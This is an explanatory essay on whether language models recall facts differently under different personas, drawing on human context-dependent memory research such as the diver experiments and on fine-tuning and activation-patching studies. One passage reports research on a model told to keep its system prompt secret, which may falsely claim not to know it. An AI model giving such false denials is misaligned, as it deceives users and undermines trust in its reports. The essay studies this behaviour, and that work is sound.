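# Whether AI models recall the same information under different personas and contexts

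## Where a language model keeps information and what a persona changes

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The character or identity that a model presents is its persona, and one model can have many. A school can set it up as a tutor, a company can give it a name of its own, and a user can ask it to talk like a historical figure. A developer who has checked a model's answers under one persona would like to rely on them under another, so it matters in practice whether the model gives the same information under all of its personas. The question also has a parallel in psychology, since people sometimes remember something better in the place where they learned it.

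Suppose somebody asks the same model in three settings which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. The plain assistant, which has no instructions about who it is, answers correctly. When the operator names the assistant Clio and describes it as a guide in a music museum, it names a different band. When the model plays a mill owner in 1880, it replies that he has never heard of the club.

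These replies are invented but plausible, and they would have different causes. The plain assistant's answer uses a fact that the model learned in training. Clio runs on the same model, so the model had the fact but failed to recall it as Clio. The mill owner's reply need not involve any failure, because nobody in 1880 could have heard of Oasis and a faithful portrayal leaves the band out. However, his reply would be the same if the model had never learned about the Boardwalk. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of where a model keeps information.

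### The weights, the context window and the memory store

A model's lasting knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that the program combines with the incoming text to compute the next word. Training sets these weights. In its first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, have it guess each next word, and adjust the weights to make the right word a little more likely next time. Developers don't enter facts by hand, but a model learns them because they help it predict text. For example, it is better at completing "Oasis played their first gig at the ..." if its weights store the name of the club. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that the facts models can recite are a side effect of this learning.

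Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more selective set of texts. It changes the same weights, and developers use it to teach an existing model new facts or new ways of behaving. The weights stay the same during an ordinary conversation and change only when someone trains the model again. According to *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, memory inside a model is harder to inspect and edit than memory outside it, and people usually find out what the weights hold by asking the model questions.

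The context window is the text that the model can read while it produces an answer. It holds any instructions, the conversation so far, documents the user has pasted in and any web search results. Anthropic, in *Understanding the context window*, also counts the text the model is writing. A person or program can add information to the window without training the model, but the information lasts only as long as the text stays there. Current flagship Claude models have room for up to a million tokens (the small pieces into which models cut text), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the app has the model summarise it, and the summary replaces the original in the window. Anthropic warns that this may drop details. The model can no longer read a dropped detail, even if the user can still scroll up to it.

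A memory store is a set of records outside the model, which software inserts into the context window of later conversations. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on a Tuesday, Claude writes it down, and on Thursday the note is inserted into a new conversation before the user's first message. Such a note can last for months, and people can inspect and update it, but it can affect an answer only after it is inserted as text. A longer context window is not a substitute because, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), it does not store information between sessions or provide a way to delete records or control access to them.

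*AI Meets Brain* (2025) uses the same division into weights, context window and external storage, but other papers divide memory differently. *Learning to Remember* groups the weights with some of the temporary numbers that a model computes while reading. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (Shan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses "long-term memory" to mean an outside database. A claim that a model "remembers" something is hard to assess without knowing which place the writer means.

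### What sets a persona

Developers usually set a persona with a system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation and tells the model who it is and how to behave. Clio's might begin "You are Clio, a guide in a museum of pop music." According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, the system prompt has its own field, and newer Claude models also accept another system message, with the same authority, partway through the conversation. A persona can therefore change mid-conversation.

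*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the prompt that requests a persona from the pattern of behaviour it produces. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona in two situations. A model can adopt the requested persona fully, partly or not at all, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) graded role-play on this scale in *The Assistant Axis*. A model told to be a lawyer falls halfway if it replies that it is a language model and can offer legal advice. The grading matters for recall because a model that explains Britpop when asked to play the mill owner may only have dropped the role.

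After pretraining alone, a language model can continue text by almost any sort of speaker. Developers then fine-tune it on dialogues in which an assistant gives helpful and accurate answers. That assistant becomes the default persona, the one a chatbot has when no system prompt or other instruction sets another. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the comparison explains, but it is useful here because an author can know things that a character does not.

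Giving a model only a new name is a small change. Clio is probably the default persona under a different name, whereas the mill owner lives in another century, uses a different vocabulary and has good reason not to know about some things.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

Language models are typically stateless, which means they keep nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone supplies it again. Even within one conversation, a program that uses Anthropic's API must by default send the full history with each request. The programmer can write the earlier "assistant" messages by hand, and the model will still continue from them. Anthropic is testing a feature called message threads, which keeps the conversation on its servers for at most an hour after the last use. This stores the conversation's text and does not change the model's weights.

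A model uses the same weights whether it answers as the plain assistant, as Clio or as the mill owner, and only its input text differs. However, a developer can build a persona by fine-tuning, which changes the weights. An operator can also give each persona a separate memory store, so Clio may lack a note that the plain assistant receives.

Personas with the same weights do not necessarily recall the same facts. At each position in the text, the model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and uses it to compute the probability of each possible next word. The hidden state is a function *h* = *f*(*W*, *s*, *q*) of the weights *W*, the system prompt *s* and the question *q*. A different *s* therefore gives a different *h*, even when *W* and *q* stay the same.

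Lu and colleagues put the same 240 questions to a model under system prompts for 275 roles. For each role, they averaged the model's hidden states over the replies to get a list of numbers. Some of the difference between two roles' lists must come from the different wording of the replies, so the lists alone cannot show that a role makes a fact harder for the model to recall.

Some made-up figures show how a fact could go missing in this way. Suppose the plain assistant's hidden state gives "Oasis" a probability of 60 per cent and the nearest rival band 25 per cent. With the museum text in front of the question, the figures might become 40 and 45. A model that always picks the likeliest word would then name the wrong band, even though the fact is still in the weights. The shift could just as well go the other way or be too small to change the answer, and only measurement can show how large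 it is in a real model.

Answers also vary by chance, because chatbots often pick a word other than the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. One wrong answer from Clio is therefore very little evidence that the persona matters. A tester has to ask the same question many times under each persona and compare the error rates.

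### Three explanations of a missing answer

When a model does not give an answer, either it never stored the information, it stored the information but did not retrieve it, or it had the information available but did not say it.

Talkie, a model by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, is a real example of a model that never stored the information in question. It learned only from English text from before 1931, as Willison reports in *Introducing talkie* (2026), so its weights cannot contain information about the first gig of a 1990s band. Talkie and the mill owner might say much the same about the Boardwalk, but no rewording or change of persona will get the band's name out of talkie. A model may still give an answer when it lacks the information. Talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows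 nothing after 1930 thinks*.

The Boardwalk question comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to illustrate a fact that a model stores but fails to retrieve. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played their first gig, but fail when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. The fact is the same, but the second question starts from the venue instead of the band. Human forgetting often looks similar. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) recounts how a memory that seemed lost can come back with the right cue.

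Calderon and colleagues test this distinction using only the model's answers. For a question *q*, let *g*(*q*) be the number of correct answers divided by the total number of correct and incorrect answers. They say a model *encodes* a fact if *g*(*q*) is above one half on at least one task that recreates the context in which the fact originally appeared. One such task gives the model the source passage up to just before the answer and has it continue. A model *knows* the fact only if *g*(*q*) is above one half on every question in a set of ordinary questions that vary the wording and include versions that swap what is given and what is asked. If a fact meets only the first condition, the model has stored it but cannot reliably retrieve it.

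The test is imperfect. A model might work out the answer from the passage, so Calderon and colleagues do not let it reason step by step when they test for storage. They also acknowledge that a fact may be in the weights even if neither of their storage tasks brings it out.

A model can have information available without stating it. Marks and colleagues discuss a model whose system prompt tells it to keep that prompt secret. When a user asks what the prompt is, the model can reply as though it did not know, or it can reply that it cannot say. In both cases the prompt is in the context window and the user doesn't get it, but only the false "I don't know" looks like a gap in memory. Marks and colleagues recommend that developers train models to say "I can't say", because training in the untruthful reply may produce a persona that is more willing to lie.

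They also imagine a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The sentence would read the same whether the author believed it or knew better and wanted the character to be wrong. With a model, a researcher can ask again without the character, and if the plain assistant answers 100°C, the weights hold the right figure. But that answer doesn't show whether the character made the fact harder to retrieve or only made it the wrong thing for that character to say, which is the harder question in the mill owner's case.

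### Recognising an answer, and habits of style

A model can fail to produce an answer and still pick it out of a list. Producing the answer from the question alone is recall, and choosing it from a list of options is recognition. "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" tests recall. The same question with a list of four bands, including Oasis, tests recognition.

Recognition is usually easier than recall, because the right name is already in the context window and the model only has to rate it above the others. A model can also pass more easily by luck or elimination. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a model that can rule out the other three bands needs no information about Oasis. Passing the multiple-choice version after failing the open question suggests that the model has stored some relevant information, but a correct answer to the open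 question is better evidence. Because recognition is easier, a persona could make recall worse without changing multiple-choice scores.

Besides facts, a model learns habits of style in training, such as writing in short sentences or ending every reply with a proverb. Shan and colleagues distinguish human memory for facts and events, which a person can put into words, from memory for skills and habits such as riding a bicycle, which requires no words. A model's habits of style are closer to the second kind. They are neither correct nor incorrect, so a tester counts how often each one appears under different personas. A missing habit is also different from a missing fact. If Clio cannot name Oasis, a museum visitor goes without an answer, whereas the mill owner may drop bullet points simply because they don't suit the persona.

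## Divers on land and under water: how context-dependent memory is measured

People have long believed that they remember something best in the place where they learned it. John Locke told of a young man who learned to dance in a room with an old trunk, and who could afterwards dance well only where that trunk, or one like it, stood in its usual place. Godden and Baddeley (1975) open *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments* with this story, but they thought the experimental evidence was far from convincing. Some psychologists had found no effect of place. Others had used very artificial places, such as an oddly shaped box of flashing coloured lights that people stood with their heads inside. Godden and Baddeley wanted two natural places that differed as much as possible, so they had divers learn words on dry land and under water.

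The diver experiment became a standard textbook example of context-dependent memory. A later attempt to replicate its result failed, but the original design is still a good way to test whether a model's recall depends on its persona.

### The 1975 experiment

Godden and Baddeley tested eighteen members of a university diving club, most of them in open water near Oban in Scotland. Technical problems forced them to replace two divers, so the results cover sixteen. Each diver heard a list of 36 unrelated words, either sitting at the water's edge or about 20 feet down, and later tried to recall the list in the same place or the other one. Every diver did all four combinations of learning place and recall place, in separate sessions about a day apart, with a different list each time.

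A recording played the words in groups of three, with pauses so that the divers could hear them over the noise of their breathing. After hearing the list twice, the divers copied down 15 digits, which cleared the last few words from their short-term memory. They then waited four minutes, long enough to get safely into or out of the water. They had two minutes to write down as many words as they could, in any order, using a pencil and board that worked under water. Godden and Baddeley varied the order of the four combinations and the lists paired with them, so that no combination always had the easiest words or always came last. They also ran most sessions just after the day's ordinary dive, so that the divers started out wet and cold whether they were going to be on land or under water.

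These are the average numbers of words that the divers recalled, out of 36:

| | Recalled on land | Recalled under water |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Learned under water | 8.4 | 11.4 |

Neither place was significantly better overall for learning or for recall. However, the divers recalled 4.9 more words from lists learned on land when they were also tested on land, and 3.0 more words from lists learned under water when they were also tested under water. If place had no effect, a pattern this strong would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

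Godden and Baddeley considered other explanations. Nobody could watch the divers on the bottom, so some might have written words down early, although their diving partners would have had to keep quiet about it. Divers who stayed in place could also have rehearsed the list during the four-minute delay, while the others were busy getting in or out of the water and handling their equipment. Or the disruption of moving might have made divers forget words.

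If rehearsal or upheaval was the cause, a dive during the four minutes between learning and recall should harm recall even when the diver returns to the place where he learned the words. Godden and Baddeley tested this with sixteen other divers, who learned and recalled words on land in two sessions. In one session they waited between learning and recall. In the other they swam a short distance, dived to about 20 feet and came back. They recalled an average of 8.4 words after waiting and 8.7 after diving, so the dive did no measurable harm.

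The check has a weakness, because both scores are about as low as the mismatched scores in the first experiment. These divers may have remembered too little for a dive to lower their scores further. Godden and Baddeley attributed the low scores to background noise and to volunteers who were not used to being tested. They also looked separately at the better scorers, who recalled 10.1 words after waiting and 10.4 after diving. This makes upheaval an unlikely reason that words learned on land were harder to recall under water. They did not run the same check on words learned under water.

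### A failed replication and a smaller average

Jaap Murre could find no published attempt to repeat the experiment. *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory* (Murre, 2021) reports his own attempt, with sixteen divers, lists of 36 Dutch words and the same four combinations of learning and recall locations. The divers did not recall more words where they had learned them. They remembered lists learned on land better than lists learned under water, wherever he tested them, and they recalled the underwater lists better on land than under water, which is the opposite of the 1975 result.

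Murre's experiment differed from the earlier one in several ways that could well have weakened an effect of place. He used a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, which is less of a change from dry land than the cold sea off Oban. His divers did all four combinations in about an hour and a half, so the earlier lists may have interfered with the later ones, and a television crew was filming them. He also sent everyone to the other place during the four-minute wait, so divers in the matching conditions changed places twice. These differences explain less convincingly why the divers recalled words learned under water better when they were on land.

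Murre also had to correct his statistics. He had first analysed the 64 scores as though they came from 64 people, when each diver had produced four. Sean Mackinnon reanalysed the public data by comparing each diver's own scores with one another. Murre (2022) explains in an addendum to the paper that this changed the *p*-value for the combined influence of learning place and recall place from 0.163 to 0.017. (A *p*-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.) The pattern was therefore significant, but it still did not match the original finding, so Murre kept his conclusion that the replication had failed.

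Psychologists often compare different kinds of experiments using an effect size called Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Murre calculated a very large *d* of at least 2.7 for the 1975 experiment. However, he derived it from a test that removes the stable differences between people with good and poor memories, which makes the effect look larger relative to the remaining variation. The published averages and standard deviations give a more comparable figure. Learning and recalling words in the same place improved the average score by just under 4 words, and the typical standard deviation was about 4.4, so *d* is about 0.9.

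That is still about three times the usual result. Smith and Vela's 2001 meta-analysis, which combined many experiments on place and memory, found an average *d* of 0.28. Smith, Handy and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of similarity on environmental context cueing*, call this effect modest but reliable overall. *Context reinstatement effects in younger and older adults' memory* (Symeonidou, Emmer and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis, covers 33 studies with 2,177 people and several types of context. It found an average of 0.32 on a nearly identical measure and no difference between younger and older adults.

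An effect of 0.3 is easy to miss. If scores follow a bell curve, a person tested in the matching context would outscore a person tested in a different one about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if context had no effect. For Godden and Baddeley's divers, it would have meant recalling a little over one extra word from a list of 36, a difference too small to detect reliably with sixteen people. The true average may be even lower, because failed experiments are harder to publish. Murre mentions that others may have tried to repeat the diving experiment, failed, and given up on publishing.

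Context-dependent memory in people seems to be real but usually small. Results vary widely around the average, with some experimenters finding very large effects and others none. The reasons for this variation are relevant to predicting how a persona might affect an AI model's recall.

### When a matching context helps

The usual explanation is encoding specificity, the principle that a cue helps someone retrieve a memory if they stored the cue as part of it. If a diver hears the word "kettle" on the sea bed and stores it along with the cold and the sound of bubbles, the same sensations can later help them recall the word. Going back down will not help if the diver was concentrating so hard on the words that they stored nothing about the sea bed.

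Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues (2020), in *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments*, tried to make people store the context. They put 64 people in a virtual ocean or on a virtual Mars, showed them 48 words one at a time, and asked whether each object would be useful for surviving there. In a surprise memory test, people recalled 32 per cent of the words when tested in the same virtual world and 26 per cent when tested in the other one. The benefit was clear for the objects they had judged useful but not significant for the rest, as one would expect if context helps mainly with things that people have connected to it. Shin and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because they did not directly control which words people connected to their surroundings.

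The effect is much bigger when each item has its own context. In one experiment, Smith and colleagues showed 99 students 30 words, each over a different five-second video of a scene such as a kitchen or a basketball game. During the recall test, they replayed ten of the videos, showed slightly different footage of another ten scenes, and left out the last ten. The students recalled the most words for the replayed videos, somewhat fewer for the different footage, and by far the fewest for the missing scenes. In earlier work with the same method, Smith and a colleague had found effect sizes above 3, and students recalled words more than five times as often when the matching videos were replayed as when they were not.

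A video shown with only one word is a specific cue for that word, while the sea bed is shared by all 36 words on a list. By the same reasoning, a persona under which a model has learned hundreds of facts should be a poor cue for any one of them. This is only a guess from the human results, but it gives some reason to expect personas to have small effects on recall.

A slight change of context may not affect recall. Wälti, Woolley and Wenderoth (2019), in *Reinstating verbal memories with virtual contexts*, changed the background colour from word to word. People recalled an average of 5.1 of 12 words when the colour at the test matched the one they had seen while learning, and 5.5 when it didn't. Shin and colleagues suspect that the colours changed too often for people to experience them as different situations. Renaming an assistant Clio might also be too slight a change to affect a model's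 recall.

Strong cues in the test also tend to shrink the effect. Someone who has to write down every word they can remember gets no hints from the test, so the surroundings may be the best cue available. The surroundings help less when a question contains a specific hint, and a recognition test supplies the answer itself. When Godden and Baddeley repeated their diving experiment in 1980 with a recognition test, testing divers where they had learned the words made no difference, according to Simply Psychology's *Context Dependent Memory*.

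However, Murre notes that more recent studies have found effects of place on recognition in some circumstances. According to *Irrelevant background context decreases mnemonic discrimination and increases false memory*, Baddeley distinguished context that merely accompanies the material from context that changes its meaning, and he expected only the second kind to affect recognition. A persona could easily change the meaning of the material. For example, the word "band" would suggest brass instruments to a mill owner in 1880, so a model playing him may interpret a question about bands differently.

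Nearly all questions put to a model contain strong cues, and even the open question about the Boardwalk names the venue. If models resemble people in this respect, such questions may show a smaller context effect than a request without cues.

Place also seems to have less effect on memory for things that people have learned in many places. Smith and colleagues cite several studies in which students did no worse in exams held outside their usual classroom, but add that exams may not depend much on memories of particular lessons. *Where and How to Learn* (Imundo and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1978 experiment in which people who studied a word list in two different rooms recalled more than people who studied it twice in one room. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is similarly varied in context, since well-known facts appear in texts by many different writers. A context effect is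 therefore more likely for a fact that a model has learned under only one persona.

The effect of changing places may also depend on the kind of remembering. *In what sense is implicit memory episodic* (2001) describes experiments in which people studied words indoors or outdoors and later saw the beginnings of words. Changing places made them worse at deliberately recalling the studied words from these beginnings. When they were only asked to complete the beginnings, the studied words still influenced their completions, but changing places made no difference.

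In state-dependent memory, recall depends in the same way on a person's internal condition. Someone who learned something while drunk, for example, may recall it better when drunk again than when sober. Diving could involve both kinds of dependence, because water pressure at depth may affect the body. Murre points out that if the effect of pressure caused the 1975 result, it would be evidence of state-dependent memory more than of an effect of place. Comparing land with water cannot separate the two, because place and pressure both change when a diver goes down. Similarly, a system prompt can change the model's name, period and tone together, so a difference in recall would not show which change was responsible.

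### Crossing facts with personas

The four-way comparison of the diving experiment is called a crossed design, and it carries over to models if two personas take the place of land and water. Because a model is stateless, the teaching has to be done by fine-tuning. An experimenter trains the model on one set of new facts, A, with persona 1's system prompt in front of the training texts, and on another set, B, with persona 2's prompt in front. The experimenter then asks for both sets under both personas and calculates

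context effect = [(A under 1 − A under 2) + (B under 2 − B under 1)] / 2

where each term is the percentage of correct answers. The first bracket is the advantage of the matching persona for facts A, and the second is its advantage for facts B. The formula takes their average. For the divers, with words in place of percentages, it gives [(13.5 − 8.6) + (11.4 − 8.4)] / 2, or 3.95 words.

The next table applies it to two invented models.

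| Invented example | A under 1 | A under 2 | B under 2 | B under 1 | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 70% | 88% | 72% | 18 points |
| Model Y | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 0 points |

Model X does better on each set of facts under the persona it learned them with, by 20 points for A and 16 for B, so its context effect is 18 points. Model Y has the same scores as model X on facts A, so an experimenter who had taught only those facts would have concluded that both models recall less outside the persona they learned with. But model Y also scores 20 points lower on facts B under persona 2, even though it learned them under that persona. It answers everything worse under persona 2, perhaps because the persona's instructions make it vague or distracted, so its context effect is zero.

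A little algebra shows why the formula removes such differences. Suppose that each score is the sum of an amount for the set of facts (*a* or *b*), an amount for the persona that is answering (*p*₁ or *p*₂), and a bonus *m* if the model learned those facts under that persona. Then:

- A under 1 − A under 2 = (*a* + *p*₁ + *m*) − (*a* + *p*₂) = *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *m*
- B under 2 − B under 1 = (*b* + *p*₂ + *m*) − (*b* + *p*₁) = *p*₂ − *p*₁ + *m*

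Adding the two lines cancels the persona amounts, and half the sum is *m*. The amounts for the facts have already cancelled within each line. So it doesn't matter if one set of facts is harder, or if one persona is a worse setting for learning, as the water was for Murre's divers.

Even a large context effect does not show whether the model failed to retrieve the facts under the other persona or only left them unsaid. The model could produce the effect without any retrieval failure by withholding only the other persona's facts, because the character it is playing wouldn't know them. If it withheld all facts equally under a persona, the omissions would cancel out like any other general difference between personas.

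The same formula would work for a person who learned some facts in each of two languages, or under each of two identities. A related score, narrowness, measures how much more often a trained habit appears under its training prompt than under other prompts. It does not need a second set of material.

### What a fair test of a model needs

The facts have to be absent from the model's earlier training. A model that already knew where Oasis first played could give the answer under either persona, whatever the experimenter had taught it. Invented facts, such as the name of a nonexistent museum's architect, are the safest choice. The experimenter should also ask all the questions before the teaching starts, to check that the model does no better than guessing.

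The experimenter should then assign the facts to the two personas at random. If the museum guide learns facts about music and the mill owner learns facts about cotton, each persona may do better on its own subject because its system prompt cues that subject. The formula would count this as a context effect. Godden and Baddeley avoided the problem by rotating their word lists, so that each list appeared in all four combinations with different divers. An experimenter can do something similar with models by training a second copy with the assignment reversed and averaging the two results.

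Researchers also need to ask each question many times under each persona, in the same wording. If a model answers a question correctly in 14 of 20 attempts under the matching persona and in 9 of 20 under the other, the difference is 25 percentage points. A single attempt under each persona could not have shown this.

Repeated testing is easier with models than with divers. Recalling a list gives a diver practice and may improve the next attempt, which is one reason to use a new list in each session. An experimenter can ask a model for the same fact under both personas, and the attempts won't affect each other as long as each starts a new conversation without a memory store.

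This makes paired statistics possible. The experimenter calculates the difference in recall between matching and non-matching personas for each fact, then averages the differences. Some facts are easier than others under every persona, and subtracting fact by fact removes this variation, much as comparing each diver with himself or herself did in the reanalysis of Murre's data. Shin and colleagues dealt with the same problem by using a statistical model that allowed for differences between words as well as between people, which improved its fit to the results.

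The number of facts limits the precision of the estimate. Suppose there are 100 facts, half in each set, and the differences have a standard deviation of 40 points. The standard error of the average is then 40 / √100, or 4 points, and the 95 per cent margin of error is about 8 points either way. An effect of 18 points would be clear, but one of 5 points would not. Asking the same 100 questions more often reduces the chance variation within each fact but does not show whether other facts would behave the same way, so 2,000 answers about 100 facts should not be treated as 2,000 independent results.

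Finally, the scores should stay well away from 0 and 100 per cent. If a model gets 97 per cent of the facts right under the wrong persona, the matching persona can add at most 3 points, however much it helps retrieval. A model that has barely learned the facts will fail under both personas, so the context effect will be close to zero. Godden and Baddeley faced this objection in their second experiment, and replied that recall of about 25 per cent left enough room for scores to fall. An experimenter fine-tuning a model has more control, and can stop training while the model still gets some answers wrong.

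## New facts asked for in wordings the model was not trained on

A persona changes many parts of a model's input at once, so this section begins with a smaller change, the wording of a request. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the sentence "The capital of Velmora is Tashen", in which both names are made up. Afterwards the model can complete "The capital of Velmora is", but it may still fail when the same request is written as a list item, "- Capital of Velmora:". Perhaps it learned the fact too weakly, or learned it well but cannot retrieve it through the second wording. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart. They call the wording used to ask for a fact its request form.

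### Learning the wordings before the facts

Jang and colleagues generated 2,000 fictional country-capital pairs and split them into two sets of 1,000. They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, a small open model with 410 million weights, and trained it in two stages.

In stage one, Jang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on the first 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." They trained another copy on the same amount of text, with the same facts written in five forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue between a user and an assistant, and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B."). They call the first copy the statement-only model and the second the five-form model.

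In stage two, both models had the same training on the other 1,000 facts, so any difference in recall had to come from stage one. The facts always appeared as statements, each about eleven times, scattered among sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers then asked for 300 of these facts in eight request forms. They ran the whole procedure eight times and averaged the results.

This table gives the percentage of capitals that each model produced correctly:

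| Request | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |

Both models recalled almost every fact in the trained wording. In the list wording, the statement-only model recalled none and the five-form model recalled 97.7 per cent.

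The statement-only model had stored the facts in its weights, since it could produce them after "The capital of X is". After the trained wording, the two models gave the right capital about the same probability, and Jang and colleagues could detect no difference, so weak learning does not explain the failure in the list wording. Even when they trained the statement-only model for four times as long, its score in the list wording stayed at zero in every run. This is a clear case of a model failing to retrieve information it had stored.

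The five-form model's success was largely limited to requests that resembled the ones in its training. The list wording never appeared in training, but it is the label form from stage one with a dash in front. The two requests that share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any stage-one form, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", improved only to 16.5 and 22.7 per cent.

What the model learned from one set of facts carried over to another, even when the practice facts were false. When stage one paired every country with another country's capital, the model later recalled 68 per cent of the new capitals, averaged over the list wording and "The capital of X:". Recall was 94 per cent after practice on currencies instead of capitals, and 1 per cent after statements alone. The practice texts differed in length and wording, so the gap between 68 and 94 may not mean much. Practice during stage two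 also helped. Writing 1 per cent of the new facts in the five forms raised recall of the others in the list wording from 0 to 12 per cent, and writing 20 per cent of them that way raised it to 74 per cent.

Training on ordinary wordings can also come after a model has memorised the facts. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had the 1.5-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise invented pairs, such as a person and that person's mother, joined only by a meaningless symbol. When the researchers asked for the facts in ordinary wordings, accuracy was 36 per cent. They then trained the model for one pass over half of the facts in a single ordinary wording, and accuracy across ten other wordings rose to 76 per cent. For facts about authors, eight passes over one fact in one wording raised accuracy to about the same level. The model also answered in German, Spanish,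 Chinese and Japanese, although this further training had been in English. Training on one fact could hardly have taught the model the other 99, so it must have given the model a way to reach facts already in its weights.

### The hidden state just before the answer

The last few words of a request mattered most in the experiment with capitals. Changing the colon at the end of the list request to "is" raised the statement-only model's recall from 0 to 94.8 per cent. Jang and colleagues tried sixteen wordings and counted how many of the final words of "The capital of X is" each one kept. Average recall was 2 per cent with one word in common, 42 with two, 59 with three and 97 with four. The earlier words also mattered. "The capital in X is" and "The chief city in X is" both keep two final words, but the model answered 89 per cent of requests with the first wording and 9 per cent with the second.

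A model predicts the next word from its hidden state at the last position in the text, so Jang and colleagues looked for the cause there. They call the hidden state just before the answer the context state. To test whether it controls recall, they used activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes.

A model computes its hidden states, which are lists of numbers, in a series of steps called layers, each of which revises the result of the one before. A researcher gives the model "The capital of X is" and records the hidden state at the last position in, say, layer 4. The researcher then gives it "- Capital of X:", replaces the hidden state at the last position in the same layer with the recorded one, and lets the model continue. The weights and the words of the request stay the same, so if the model now names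 the right capital, something in the recorded hidden state made the difference.

With this replacement, the statement-only model's recall in the list wording rose from 0 to 96.3 per cent. The opposite replacement, from the list wording into the trained wording, cut recall from 99.7 to 2.3 per cent. Random numbers of the same overall size did not restore any recall, and neither did replacing the hidden state at the country's name.

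To check whether the copied state simply contained the answer, Jang and colleagues copied a state from a request about a different country. The model still recalled the right capital in 95.1 per cent of cases, and in 94.6 per cent when the state came from a request about a currency. The copied state therefore can't have supplied the capital. It put the model in a condition in which it could retrieve a fact from its own weights.

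In the early layers, much of this effect comes from the last word. Replacing the state in the earliest layer amounts to replacing the colon with "is", which was already known to work. At layer 4, a state from the sentence "The weather today is" still restored 73 per cent of the answers. By layer 6, a state from that sentence restored only 2 per cent, while one from a currency request still restored 76 per cent. At that depth, the useful part of the state seems to depend on the model having read a request about some particular thing.

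The two models' hidden states also differed in a way that fits their scores. For the same fact, the statement-only model's states after the list wording and after the trained wording grew less similar from layer to layer, while the five-form model's stayed similar.

Jang and colleagues then changed the hidden state during training but not during the test. They took the statement-only model after stage one and trained it on the usual sentences, but just before each capital they shifted the hidden state towards the one that a list, label or question would produce. Recall after "The capital of X:", a wording they had not used to calculate the shifts, was 94.3 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent after ordinary training and 10.0 per cent after random shifts of the same size. The model had read the same sentences in each case, so its hidden state while it learned a fact affected which requests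 could retrieve the fact later. The result resembles encoding specificity in people, with the hidden state acting as the stored cue.

The larger models in the study showed the same pattern, though less clearly. In Pythia-1.4B, the shift raised recall after the prompt "The capital of X:" from 27 to 90 per cent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised recall from 48 to 99 per cent, but random shifts also raised it to 72 per cent.

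### Text at a distance from the answer

A system prompt also changes the hidden state, but it usually comes long before the answer. Jang and colleagues did not test system prompts. In their closest experiment, they put a 30-token passage, unrelated to the facts, before every request. The passage did not change which wordings worked. The statement-only model still recalled nothing in the list wording and everything in the trained wording. The five-form model scored 99.5 per cent in the list wording with the passage and 97.7 per cent without it.

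This gives some reason to expect that a persona will do little harm to recall, as long as the question ends in the same words. If Clio and the plain assistant get the same question about the Boardwalk, the last words before the answer are also the same, and the museum text comes earlier.

But the preamble did not give the models a persona or instructions on how to answer, and they could ignore it without doing worse. The models were also small and had not been fine-tuned as assistants. Developers train chatbots to follow a system prompt throughout a conversation, which means training them to let distant text affect every answer. Real system prompts are also often much longer than 30 tokens.

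The way the models learned the facts may also have affected the results. Each fact followed a few changing sentences from Wikipedia, so the models practiced recalling capitals after irrelevant text. A persona experiment would put the same prompt before the same facts every time, and the model could come to depend on that prompt to recall them. Adding a passage only at test time cannot reveal such dependence.

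*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the text before a fact can matter when a model learns it. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on biographies of 10,000 made-up people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, job, employer and blood type, always in that order. They then trained the model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, where it answered 35.9 per cent of the questions correctly. A second copy, which saw the biographies and practice questions mixed together from the start, answered 74.7 per cent correctly.

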